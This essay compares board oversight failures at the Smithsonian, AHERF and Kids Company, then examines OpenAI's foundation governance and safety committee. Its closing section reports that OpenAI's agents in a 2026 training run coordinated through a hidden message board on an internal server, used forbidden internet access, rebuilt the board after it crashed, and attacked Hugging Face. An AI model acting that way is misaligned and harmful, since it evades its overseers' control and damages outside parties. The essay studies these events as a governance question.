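Hospital scores can show that a board chair was wrong about the quality of care, but not what the chair had read or asked. Official investigators can sometimes find out, because they can demand documents and question witnesses. In its inquiry into Kids Company, a British children's charity that closed in 2015, the charity regulator interviewed trustees under oath and had access to about 500,000 electronic documents.

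In the United States, the chief executive of the Smithsonian Institution resigned in 2007 over his spending, and the Allegheny Health, Education, and Research Foundation (AHERF), a Pennsylvania hospital group, went bankrupt in 1998. The evidence about what directors knew is much fuller for Kids Company than for AHERF, where the main analysis came from academics.

### The Smithsonian's regents and the Secretary's pay

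The Smithsonian runs museums and research centres, and about 70 percent of its money comes from taxpayers. In 2007 its board, known as the regents, included Chief Justice John Roberts and Vice President Dick Cheney. Its chief executive is called the Secretary.

Lawrence Small's pay as Smithsonian Secretary rose 71 percent, from $536,000 in 2000 to $915,000 in 2006, according to History News Network's *Report Blasts Pay of Ex-Chief of Smithsonian*. The justification was his supposed talent for fundraising, but the Smithsonian raised less private money in 2006 than in 1999, under his predecessor. A regent who saw both sets of figures together could easily have questioned the increases.

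But the full board did not learn the details of Small's pay until journalists published them, according to an independent review reported by The Washington Times (2007). Small received an allowance for half of his housing costs in return for making his home available for official hospitality. The calculation assumed a mortgage rate of 8.5 percent, far above the average at the time. On a $1 million loan, for example, a year's interest is $85,000 at 8.5 percent and $60,000 at 6 percent. This assumption gave Small the maximum allowance every year, between $150,000 and $190,000. A regent who knew only that the Secretary had a housing allowance would have had little reason to object.

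Small may also have tried to influence what the Smithsonian's inspector general investigated. Atwood reports that Debra Ritt, who formerly held that post, told The Washington Post that Small asked her in 2006 to drop an inquiry into the institution's business division and suggested she look at construction spending instead. This is only Ritt's account, and it doesn't show that Small controlled who could speak to the regents. If she is right, he tried to influence the work of one of the few officials who could have told the regents something he hadn't.

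The regents did get an independent warning in January 2007, when the acting inspector general sent them a report on executive pay and an outside audit of Small's expenses. In the proceedings of a June meeting, the Smithsonian Board of Regents (2007) noted that the audit had found unauthorised or unsupported transactions. Some expenses "could be considered lavish or extravagant", but there was "no evidence that the expenses were solely for personal benefit". The regents ruled on the report as their audit committee recommended, and Small kept his job.

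In February The Washington Post revealed that the inspector general had questioned almost $90,000 of spending. Senator Charles Grassley attacked Small's "champagne lifestyle at taxpayer expense", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Smithsonian Undertakes Review of Its Governance*. The regents had known about the audit before the Post's story, but Small resigned only in March, after the story ran.

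The regents then appointed a committee of three outsiders, led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of the federal government's audit office. The committee interviewed current and former regents and employees and reviewed more than 15,000 pages of documents. It concluded that the regents had let Small create an "imperialistic and insular culture" by "failing to provide badly needed oversight", as quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Report Faults Smithsonian Board for Governance Violations* (2007). The regents replied that the committee might have overlooked the institution's successes, but noted that the outside committee's recommendations largely matched those of their own governance committee.

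Lack of time is one likely reason such able people asked so few questions. The Chief Justice and the Vice President have demanding jobs, and at a hearing in June the Senate Rules Committee (2007) asked whether they should become nonvoting members. The regents' eminence may also have reassured their colleagues. A regent sitting beside the Chief Justice could easily assume that somebody careful had read the Secretary's contract. Both explanations are inferences, and neither fully accounts for the board's response in January, when the regents had the audit.

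### AHERF's expansion on borrowed money

AHERF, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, aggressively bought hospitals and doctors' practices in the Philadelphia area. In its 1997 financial year it had $2.05 billion in revenue and $1.18 billion in debt, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *AHERF It May Have Started with a Bang*. By the time it filed for bankruptcy 13 months later, it was losing almost $1 million a day. Burns's *Lessons from the Allegheny Bankruptcy* puts the final debt at $1.3 billion, owed to 65,000 creditors.

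The strategy was popular among academic medical centres in the mid-1990s, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Patient Died*, which makes the board's support for it easier to understand. A board should still ask whether a popular strategy suits its own organisation. The timing was also bad, because payments to hospitals were falling. Burns (2000), in *The fall of the house of AHERF*, attributes the collapse to many actors and factors. Psychiatric Times' *River of Red Ink Swamps Allegheny Health System* questioned whether even a well-run health system could survive in those conditions. If it could not, closer oversight might have reduced the losses without preventing the bankruptcy.

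What the directors knew is less clear. Boards normally have to approve borrowing on this scale, so the directors presumably ratified the expansion. An early warning came in autumn 1997, when the chief executive, Sherif Abdelhak, announced in an in-house publication that lower payments and higher costs around Philadelphia had cost the group $110 million. Abdelhak was out of his job by 5 June 1998, and AHERF filed for bankruptcy on 21 July, according to the timeline in TribLive's *AHERF deal gives $90M to creditors*.

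Abdelhak published the bad news himself, so he can't have hidden all of it, but he attributed the losses to payments and costs. Directors who accepted this explanation would have had less reason to question the acquisitions. His successor was his longtime lieutenant, Anthony Sanzo. During the crisis, the board may have wanted someone who knew the organisation, but it was still relying on the same management team.

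AHERF also raided endowments to keep itself running. Abdelhak later pleaded no contest to misusing charitable funds and was sentenced to more than 11 months in county prison, according to Health Care Renewal's *That Recent Unpleasantness* (2007). The directors responsible for the endowments either didn't know about the transfers or knew and failed to stop them. Better reporting could have solved the problem only if they didn't know.

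The group's structure could have made such transfers harder to notice. When a parent organisation and its subsidiaries have separate boards, each board may assume that another is checking. If the same people sit on several boards, the extra boards add little independent scrutiny. How much either problem contributed to AHERF's collapse is uncertain. Health Care Renewal blamed deference to "imperial CEOs" and also complained that it could find no reasonably complete public account of the case.

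When AHERF went bankrupt, thousands of people lost their jobs, it sold eight hospitals to a for-profit chain at very low prices, and unsecured creditors recovered about 12 cents on the dollar.

### Kids Company's trustees and three verdicts

At Kids Company, investigators had far better evidence of what the board knew, but they still disagreed about whether it had failed.

Camila Batmanghelidjh founded the charity in 1996 and ran it until it closed. It gave vulnerable young people counselling, meals and sometimes cash, and it promised never to turn away a child in need. Its spending grew from £2.4 million in 2004 to £23 million in 2013, according to *Charity Inquiry*, a 2022 report by the regulator, the Charity Commission. At the end of 2013 it had £434,000 in reserves, enough to cover about a week of spending.

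The auditors warned about the low reserves in their letters for 2011, 2012 and 2013, but the trustees (the charity's directors) kept putting money into expansion. The trustees did see that private donations couldn't keep growing to match demand, and from autumn 2013 they lobbied the government for a much larger grant.

In late November 2014 the interim finance director, Diane Hamilton, raised serious concerns about the charity's finances. The trustees insisted on tighter controls on loans, and by early December they had concluded that Batmanghelidjh's role needed to change. Staff drew up a detailed contingency plan, though more slowly than the trustees wanted. The trustees pushed for cuts in March 2015, but Batmanghelidjh resisted change, and a larger restructuring replaced the contingency plan. By June the charity owed the tax authority about £1.16 million.

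The restructuring would have made the charity smaller and given it a new chief executive. Officials had concluded that the grant was poor value for money, but a minister directed them to pay it, and the government paid £3 million towards the restructuring on 30 July. The next day the charity told the Charity Commission that the police were investigating allegations of sexual and physical abuse. The charity said the publicity had put its donations in doubt, and it closed on 5 August. The police found no evidence of a crime and ended their investigation in January 2016.

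That same month, Parliament's Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee published the harshest verdict. The committee said the trustees had "repeatedly ignored auditors' clear warnings" and were primarily responsible for the collapse. It also said they lacked the experience in youth services and psychotherapy to question Batmanghelidjh's decisions.

The Official Receiver, who handles insolvent companies, then tried to have the trustees and Batmanghelidjh disqualified from running companies. Falk (2021) rejected the case after a ten-week trial, in *Re Keeping Kids Company*. She found that the trustees had properly scrutinized spending and had the final say over Batmanghelidjh. She also found that the restructuring would probably have worked without the abuse allegations.

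Falk's finding on reserves most directly undercuts the parliamentary committee's account. She found that reserves covering three months of spending, a common target, would have been "well short" of what the charity needed. Three months of spending was about £5.75 million. The police investigation lasted over five months, and Batmanghelidjh thought donors would have needed at least six more to regain confidence. Eleven months of spending at the 2013 rate would have come to about £21 million, though the charity could have managed with less by cutting costs or keeping some of its income.

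Still, the trustees could win this case without having governed well. The Official Receiver had to prove "incompetence of a high degree", and Falk explained that courts are lenient with honest charity trustees because harsher treatment would deter volunteers. She accepted that the trustees had let spending grow before securing the income to pay for it. She also said she had to decide whether any competent director would have considered an earlier restructuring the only reasonable choice, not just whether it would have been reasonable.

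The Charity Commission applied a less demanding test in 2022. It agreed that nobody had been dishonest, but found that repeatedly paying taxes and workers late was mismanagement and that the trustees should have acted earlier. Civil Society's *Charity Commission criticises Kids Company over failure to build up reserves* reports that the former trustees were disappointed that the Commission had reached a different conclusion from the court. Batmanghelidjh called the Commission's report a "travesty".

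She challenged the report in court, and a former colleague continued the case after her death in 2024. Sheldon (2025), in *R (Kerman) v The Charity Commission*, upheld the mismanagement finding, for which he saw "ample evidence". But he ruled two passages irrational. In one, the Commission implied that some payments to the charity's most expensive clients were unjustified, without mentioning Falk's finding that the trustees had scrutinised them. In the other, it implied that higher reserves might have saved the charity, without addressing Falk's contrary finding. The Commission amended its report.

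The verdicts conflict less than they appear to. The trustees followed the finances closely and understood the danger, but acted late. They expected more government money, with some reason, and depended on a chief executive who resisted cuts. At the Smithsonian, by contrast, the board as a whole lacked basic facts about the Secretary's pay.

The board seems to have monitored the charity's results less well. Kids Company said it supported 36,000 people, a figure that included classmates and relatives of the children it worked with. The chair, Alan Yentob, told investigators that he sometimes argued with Batmanghelidjh about the numbers, but the charity still published the figure in its annual report without explaining how it had been calculated. The parliamentary committee found too little evidence that the charity's work was effective. A 2013 report from the London School of Economics had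 been much more favourable, so the trustees had some outside support for believing that the work was effective.

### What the three boards had in common

Familiar explanations for failed oversight are a dominant chief executive, filtered information reaching the board, and board members with prestige instead of expertise, but the evidence for them varies a good deal between the cases.

| | Smithsonian | AHERF | Kids Company |
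|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant chief executive | Yes, according to the review committee | Alleged by a critic | Central and resistant to change, but under the trustees' control according to the High Court |
| Information kept from the board | The whole board did not know the details of the Secretary's pay | Unclear | Little sign of it on finances |
| Prestige in place of expertise | Plausible, given the regents' other jobs | Unclear | Trustees skilled in other fields, but with no apparent background in youth services or psychotherapy |
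| What came just before the chief executive left or the organisation closed | Press reports | Heavy losses | Abuse allegations and the loss of donations |

The Kids Company case suggests that a board can depend on a chief executive who doesn't dominate it. Batmanghelidjh didn't control the board's votes or, on Falk's findings, overrule its decisions. But she was an extraordinary fundraiser, and the restructuring needed the support of a philanthropist who insisted that she stay involved. The trustees had the legal power to dismiss her and good information about the finances, but dismissing her could have lost the charity its income. More information would not have solved this problem. A credible successor might have, but Larcker and Meehan found that many boards have no succession plan.

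The Kids Company judgments also qualify the point about expertise. Sheldon thought it self-evident that trustees with experience in the charity's field might question its staff more effectively, but he saw no suggestion in the Commission's report that the clinical decisions had been poor. Falk held that part-time directors may rely on full-time staff unless they have reason to doubt them. So the trustees' lack of expertise made them more dependent on the staff, but nobody showed that it led to bad treatment.

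The boards of both the Smithsonian and Kids Company received professional warnings before the crisis became public. The Smithsonian's regents had an audit but didn't remove the Secretary, and Kids Company's trustees had letters from their auditors but didn't build up reserves. These two cases give reason to doubt that more reporting would be enough to fix weak oversight, though they can't establish it.

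### Boards that do the same things without disaster

Inquiries start with a failure, so they can't show how often the weaknesses they find do no harm. Without that figure, nobody can tell how dangerous those weaknesses are.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 charities collapse in a given year, and inquiries find that 8 of the 10 had a dominant chief executive. If 300 of the 1,000 charities had one, the risk of collapse was:

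With a dominant chief executive: 8/300 ≈ 2.7%

Without one: 2/700 ≈ 0.3%

Having a dominant chief executive would then be associated with about nine times the risk. But if 800 of the charities had a dominant chief executive, the risk would be 1 percent both with one (8/800) and without one (2/200). Dominance would then make no difference, even though the inquiries would have found the same thing. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

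These weaknesses are probably also common in nonprofits that don't collapse. Many directors of Peppiatt's legal-services nonprofit knew as little about their executive's pay as the Smithsonian's regents did, yet the organisation seemed to be doing well. Most of the charities in Ostrower's survey whose boards didn't check progress on the mission presumably never had a scandal. Kids Company itself lasted 18 years with a chief executive at the centre of everything.

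Public inquiries also cover an unusual set of failures. Kids Company had celebrity supporters and millions of pounds in public money, and the Smithsonian had the Chief Justice on its board. A small charity that fails because its treasurer neglected the job rarely gets an inquiry.

Harris and colleagues' matched comparison of thefts deals with this problem better, but Form 990 doesn't record whether directors felt able to question the chief executive. Inquiries are one of the few ways to see how a board responded to a warning. They are more useful for showing how oversight can fail than for estimating how often it does.

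### Warnings that look clearer afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Investigators of a failed board are especially prone to this error, because they start from the failure and search the files for warning signs.

The parliamentary committee wrote of "clear warnings" at Kids Company, but a trustee at the time would have seen a risk that the charity had survived before, alongside several reasons for confidence. The auditors who warned the charity about its reserves also approved its accounts without qualification, and in May 2014 they described that year's expected income as "healthy and also achievable". In September 2014, two months before she raised the alarm, Hamilton was content for the accounts to treat the charity as able to continue operating. The charity had also raised enough extra money in earlier years to meet growing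 demand.

In January 2007, the Smithsonian's regents read the audit's remark about "lavish" expenses together with the finding of no evidence that the expenses were solely for Small's benefit. The remark looks damning now that he has resigned.

Investigators can also leave out evidence that makes a decision look reasonable. Falk noted that the Official Receiver's reports had little detail on the trustees' talks with the government, which she considered essential for understanding why they waited. The reports had over 100 pages on individual clients, although the Official Receiver was not challenging any particular spending on them. Sheldon quotes Falk's finding that the minutes of trustees' meetings understated how much the trustees had discussed the most expensive clients. An investigator with only the minutes would have thought the board more passive than it was.

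It is fairer to pick a date and ask what a competent director would have done with the information available then. The Official Receiver had argued that the trustees should have known the charity's model was unsustainable by two dates, one in September 2013 and the other in November 2014. Falk examined what they knew on each date and found that they still had reasonable grounds to expect more government money. She also found that even Hamilton's notes from November 2014 recorded a belief that the charity could make cuts and still provide a good service.

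The risk of judging with hindsight doesn't excuse every failure, however. The regents could have asked to see the Secretary's contract without predicting anything. Kids Company's trustees couldn't have foreseen the abuse allegations, but their auditors had told them three years in a row that the charity had little protection against any shock. Larger reserves probably would not have saved the charity, but they might have given the trustees time to close it in a more orderly way. Sheldon allowed that criticism to stand.

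## What the governing documents of AI companies allow

Investigators could work out what Kids Company's trustees knew because they had the charity's files. Nobody seems to have published an equally thorough inquiry into the OpenAI Foundation's board, although some of its directors testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk v. Altman. Outsiders have the agreements OpenAI made when it restructured in October 2025, which show fairly clearly what the board is allowed to do but not how it acts in practice.

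### How the foundation controls the company

OpenAI's business belongs to OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. OpenAI first proposed a structure that would end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both attorneys general then set conditions for letting the restructuring go ahead. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

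The fullest public text is a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit foundation. The foundation holds a special class of shares in the company, Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell material assets, or create most kinds of new shares with a vote on directors. An investor could therefore buy all the other shares without gaining the right to choose the company's directors. This largely removes the takeover threat that Fama and Jensen thought disciplined corporate boards.

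The power to remove directors is less exclusive than the power to appoint them. The memorandum describes only the appointment power as "sole", and in November 2025 Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates critical of the restructuring, called the right to remove directors "non-exclusive". The memorandum doesn't identify who else has that right.

These powers last as long as the foundation keeps its Class N shares, and only the foundation's board can give them up. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material weakening of its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense. The memorandum doesn't mention a veto, but the notice would give the state time to go to court.

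OpenAI also promised the state regular contact. Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available four times a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not yet published the first one when Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance in September.

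### Two boards with mostly the same members

The foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors is a weaker check when the same people sit on both boards. In late October 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. If removing a company director took a simple majority of the foundation's board (its bylaws may set a different rule), removal would need six votes. The two directors who serve only on the foundation's board would have to persuade at least four who also sit on the company's board.

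OpenAI's *Our structure* says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance". This is a reasonable aim, because separate boards can each assume that the other is checking, as may have happened at AHERF. Shared directors also learn about the business directly. But the foundation's board is supposed to judge how well the company's board is doing, and nine of its members would be judging their own work.

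Both attorneys general required a second foundation-only director within a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, filled that seat in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum but counts the requirement as met.

On a strict reading, Christiano's appointment may not satisfy the California memorandum, which says that at least one "current" foundation director, in addition to the safety committee's chair, will serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI's own page also says that a second director will "transition" to that role. Christiano was new, and none of the directors who sat on both boards in 2025 is known to have left the company's board. Delaware's condition is clearly satisfied, because it requires only two foundation-only directors. Appointing a new director instead of moving a current one made some difference to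 the overlap between the boards. Since the restructuring, the number of foundation-only directors has risen from one to two, while the number on both boards has risen from seven to nine.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The foundation controls safety most directly through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require measures to reduce risk, and it can halt a release even if the release falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also says that a contract between the foundation and the company will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

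The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The company's charter requires those directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests.

These powers are strong, but their limits are hard to determine. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not published the contract or said what it counts as a safety and security issue. The memorandum is also more explicit about halting releases than about stopping a training run or an internal test, though the committee's authority over "model development" may well cover both. Authority over internal tests matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested inside OpenAI. As of September, the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding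 when a model is safe to release, had not been updated since April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop deployment.

Kolter's right to information is also limited. He is entitled to see what the company's directors see, but he may not learn about anything managers leave out of the board's papers. The chief executives Maitlis observed at two British orchestras kept their influence in a similar way.

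The committee has used some of its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. As Not For Private Gain points out, the public doesn't know when or why the committee made these requests, so it is hard to tell whether it was stopping something dangerous or asking for a missing test result.

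In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen devote a section to whether AI startups should have to set up a similar board committee on security and safety. OpenAI's case suggests that such a law would need to specify what the committee can stop and who supplies its information.

### Conditions that could weaken oversight

The table applies conditions from the research on nonprofit boards to the foundation.

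| Condition | The foundation's board |
|---|---|
| Chief executive helps to choose directors | Not stated in the agreements |
| Chief executive has a vote | Present |
| Directors have to raise money | Apparently absent, but the foundation depends on the company's value |
| Directors have little time | Likely, since many have other jobs; the agreements set no hours |
| Directors are paid | Not stated in the agreements |
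| Directors lack relevant expertise | Absent for at least two directors |
| Board lacks its own staff | It has a right to staff, but no oversight staff are publicly known |

The agreements require the company to have a nominating committee of independent directors, but they don't cover how the foundation fills its own seats. If the foundation's board chooses its own successors, as most nonprofit boards do, the nine directors who also serve the company have most of the votes on who joins. The bylaws would show who votes on new directors but not necessarily who suggests the candidates, since an executive with no formal part in nominations can still recommend a friend.

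Altman has a vote on both boards. In Ostrower's survey, having the chief executive as a voting board member was associated with weaker financial oversight. His position differs a little from that of the executives she studied, because he runs the company and not the foundation. He still helps to govern the foundation, though he is the person it most needs to supervise. In September 2026 the foundation had no chief executive of its own, and no senior manager whose job was to look at the company from the outside.

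The memorandum protects some committees from management's influence more carefully than others. It reserves the company's audit, pay and nominating committees for independent directors, but its only membership rule for the foundation's safety committee concerns the chair. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported in 2025 that the foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". The governing documents can neither support nor refute this, because it is a claim about how the directors behave.

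Many of the directors have demanding jobs elsewhere. Taylor runs the software company Sierra, and Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead the banks Nubank and BNY. Kolter headed a university department when he joined the board, and Christiano is a technical adviser in the US government, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. These commitments don't show that the directors neglect the foundation, but overseeing it is probably much more work than reading a small charity's accounts, and the agreements don't require a minimum number of hours.

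They don't mention directors' pay either. The foundation reports each director's pay, including pay from related organisations, and average weekly hours on its Form 990. In Ostrower's survey, paid directors did not monitor more actively than unpaid ones, but the form of payment could matter. A director paid in the company's shares would lose money if a safety decision lowered the share price.

The foundation's board seems to have more relevant expertise than most of the boards in the earlier studies. When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment, he directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and worked on AI safety. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later evaluated advanced models for the government. These two are also the only directors who don't sit on the company's board, so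 the directors best able to question the company's safety work have the fewest duties to it.

Christiano also seems willing to criticise. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Still, two directors out of 11 can be outvoted. Expertise also doesn't guarantee an accurate picture, as the overconfident chairs of English hospitals showed.

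### A right to staff

Unlike a small charity, the foundation has a legal remedy for its dependence on management for information. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff, technology and research that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

It isn't clear that the foundation uses it for oversight. The coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the foundation had hired people to make grants. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition considers this a worrying departure from the restructuring agreements.

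That may read too much into his answer, because he was asked about staff for safety research, which the foundation doesn't need to do itself. The committee may also have help that nobody has announced. But if its helpers are borrowed employees, they will later return to the managers whose work they checked. Analysts employed by the foundation would be more independent, and the foundation can afford them.

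The foundation also relies on the company in smaller ways. Directors who sit on both boards must have yearly training on how to keep their duties separate, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. A deputy general counsel from OpenAI's operating company signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. But according to OpenAI, independent financial advisers advised the foundation's board on the restructuring's terms.

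### From donors to the share price

The foundation doesn't need its directors to raise money. At the restructuring it received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Its share had probably shrunk by March 2026, when the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares, the foundation's stake became:

26% × (852 − 122)/852 ≈ 22.3%

That was worth about $190 billion, so the foundation had grown richer while owning less of the company.

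Nearly all of this wealth depends on the company that the board is supposed to restrain. Suppose the safety committee blocked an important model and the company's value fell by 10 percent, or $85 billion. The foundation would lose:

22.3% × $85 billion ≈ $19 billion

In March 2026 the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At that rate, this decision would cost it as much as 19 years of grants. The 10 percent is invented, but it shows how fundraising pressure could return in another form, because directors who don't have to raise money can still lose the foundation a great deal of it by doing their job.

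The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out only if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so that would mean about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Above that level, the foundation gets more shares the higher the price goes. Because the warrant pays nothing below it, whether the company has grown fivefold or collapsed, the warrant on its own rewards taking risks for very fast growth. OpenAI accurately describes the warrant as linking the foundation's resources to the company's long-term value, but that link also gives the foundation a financial reason not to slow the company down.

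This pressure should be weaker than a charity's need to meet its payroll. The foundation planned to spend less than 1 percent of its wealth in a year, so a paper loss of $19 billion would not force it to cancel any grants. Its directors don't receive its wealth personally. A long-term owner also has a reason to avoid disasters, since they can destroy the company's value, but that reason doesn't extend to harm to outsiders that the company never has to pay for.

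The rule on safety decisions adds protection because the foundation is itself a shareholder, so the company's directors may not weigh its financial interests against safety. But a director could argue that more money for grants would advance the mission and may therefore be considered, and the memorandum doesn't clearly rule this out. California's lawsuit suggests that the rule may not have worked in practice. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the July attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI disputes the state's case.

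Not For Private Gain counted six of OpenAI's ten directors in September, including Altman, with commercial ties to the company or its market. Vélez's and Vince's banks are both OpenAI customers. Such ties don't always push directors towards haste, since a bank that uses OpenAI's models has good reason to want them secure.

Owning shares in a supplier creates a more direct conflict of interest. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges a pattern of self-dealing and cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman and D'Angelo held shares. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides which ones qualify. OpenAI must also have conflict-of-interest policies, though it has not published the details.

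A stock market listing could make the financial pressure more visible. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) describes a possible debut in 2027. After a listing, directors would see the market's reaction to a delayed model within minutes. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

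### The critics and Anthropic's trust

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about delays is some evidence against this, although a delay is much easier to accept than a refusal. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* replies to such criticism by calling the structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". That comparison could be true even if Weissman is mostly right, because an ordinary company has no nonprofit above it.

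Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that these differences in structure matter much. She argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose parent is a conventional corporation, all resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, because AI is so expensive to develop. Anthropic, for example, reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. All three companies clearly face strong pressure to raise capital. But she compares only three companies, which also differ in their products and leaders, so it is hard to know how any of them would have behaved under another structure.

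Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors to the company's board. The trust is not a nonprofit board, so research on nonprofit directors applies to it less directly. The trustees mainly have to choose good directors, who then supervise the managers. This could make it easier for trustees to replace a director who has become too close to management, since they would be judging someone else's work. But trustees are further from the company than the directors are, so they may find it harder to notice that this has happened.

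## How boards have acted at AI companies

Nearly all the public evidence on how a nonprofit board behaves when it controls an AI company comes from two periods at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him five days later, and former directors and executives have since testified about the events. In 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the company then paused training more than once and shelved a model it had planned to release.

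Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo is still on OpenAI's board, so a weakness the board had in 2023 may no longer exist in 2026.

### What the directors knew in 2023

When the board dismissed Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors who dismissed him, explained this in a video deposition that the jury saw in Musk v. Altman. She described resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had joined in 2018 hoping that the nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, but it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

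Helen Toner, another of the four, gave examples in a 2024 podcast interview. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

The directors who dismissed Altman have an interest in showing that they had good reason. But Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced him, described similar behaviour towards his managers. She testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Murati later founded her own AI company, so she isn't a neutral witness either.

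Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy. Asked whether he always told the truth, he answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. The claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board.

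If the directors' account is right, this was a severe case of information dependence, and they partly overcame it by listening to other executives. One of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was also a director. Fama and Jensen worried that managers on a nonprofit board would collude, but Sutskever helped to remove the chief executive. However, this safeguard was slow. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

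The board has since lost that source of information. Not For Private Gain noted that by September 2026 Altman was the only director who worked for the company. The anonymous employee hotline that the new board announced in March 2024 could partly replace what was lost. Holtfreter's fraud study gives some support for hotlines, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether employees have used this one to reach the directors.

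### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, the new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The firm found that trust between Altman and the earlier board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

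OpenAI has cited this last finding against its critics, and it counts against the popular story that the board had discovered a dangerous model. It is a weaker reply to McCauley. A board that can't trust what its chief executive says has an oversight problem even if it knows of no dangerous product, because it would have trouble finding out about one. The review also came from a board whose first members had joined under the deal to bring Altman back. They may have judged fairly, but outsiders can't check their conclusion without the full report.

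### Who knew about the agents before July

On 12 May 2026, Zico Kolter testified about the safety committee's two formal requests to delay models. By coincidence, an OpenAI agent in a training run first left a note for other agents on an internal server that same day. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they came to use the server as a message board.

Some OpenAI employees saw signs of trouble well before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. The security team rebuilt it, and OpenAI restarted its evaluations. The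 leaders who handled that incident didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant.

Within days the agents had rebuilt the message board and broken into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its investigators connected the agents to the attack.

The earliest public sign that the safety committee knew of the attack is a statement OpenAI (2026) issued on 21 July and later updated. In it, OpenAI says it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls and that the committee was overseeing its review of the attack. The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’: Hugging Face CEO demands answers from OpenAI* reports that a spokesperson repeated the point about oversight a few days later. Neither statement gives the date when the committee was first told. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether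 the committee had any part in the events leading to the attack or had heard about the earlier escapes.
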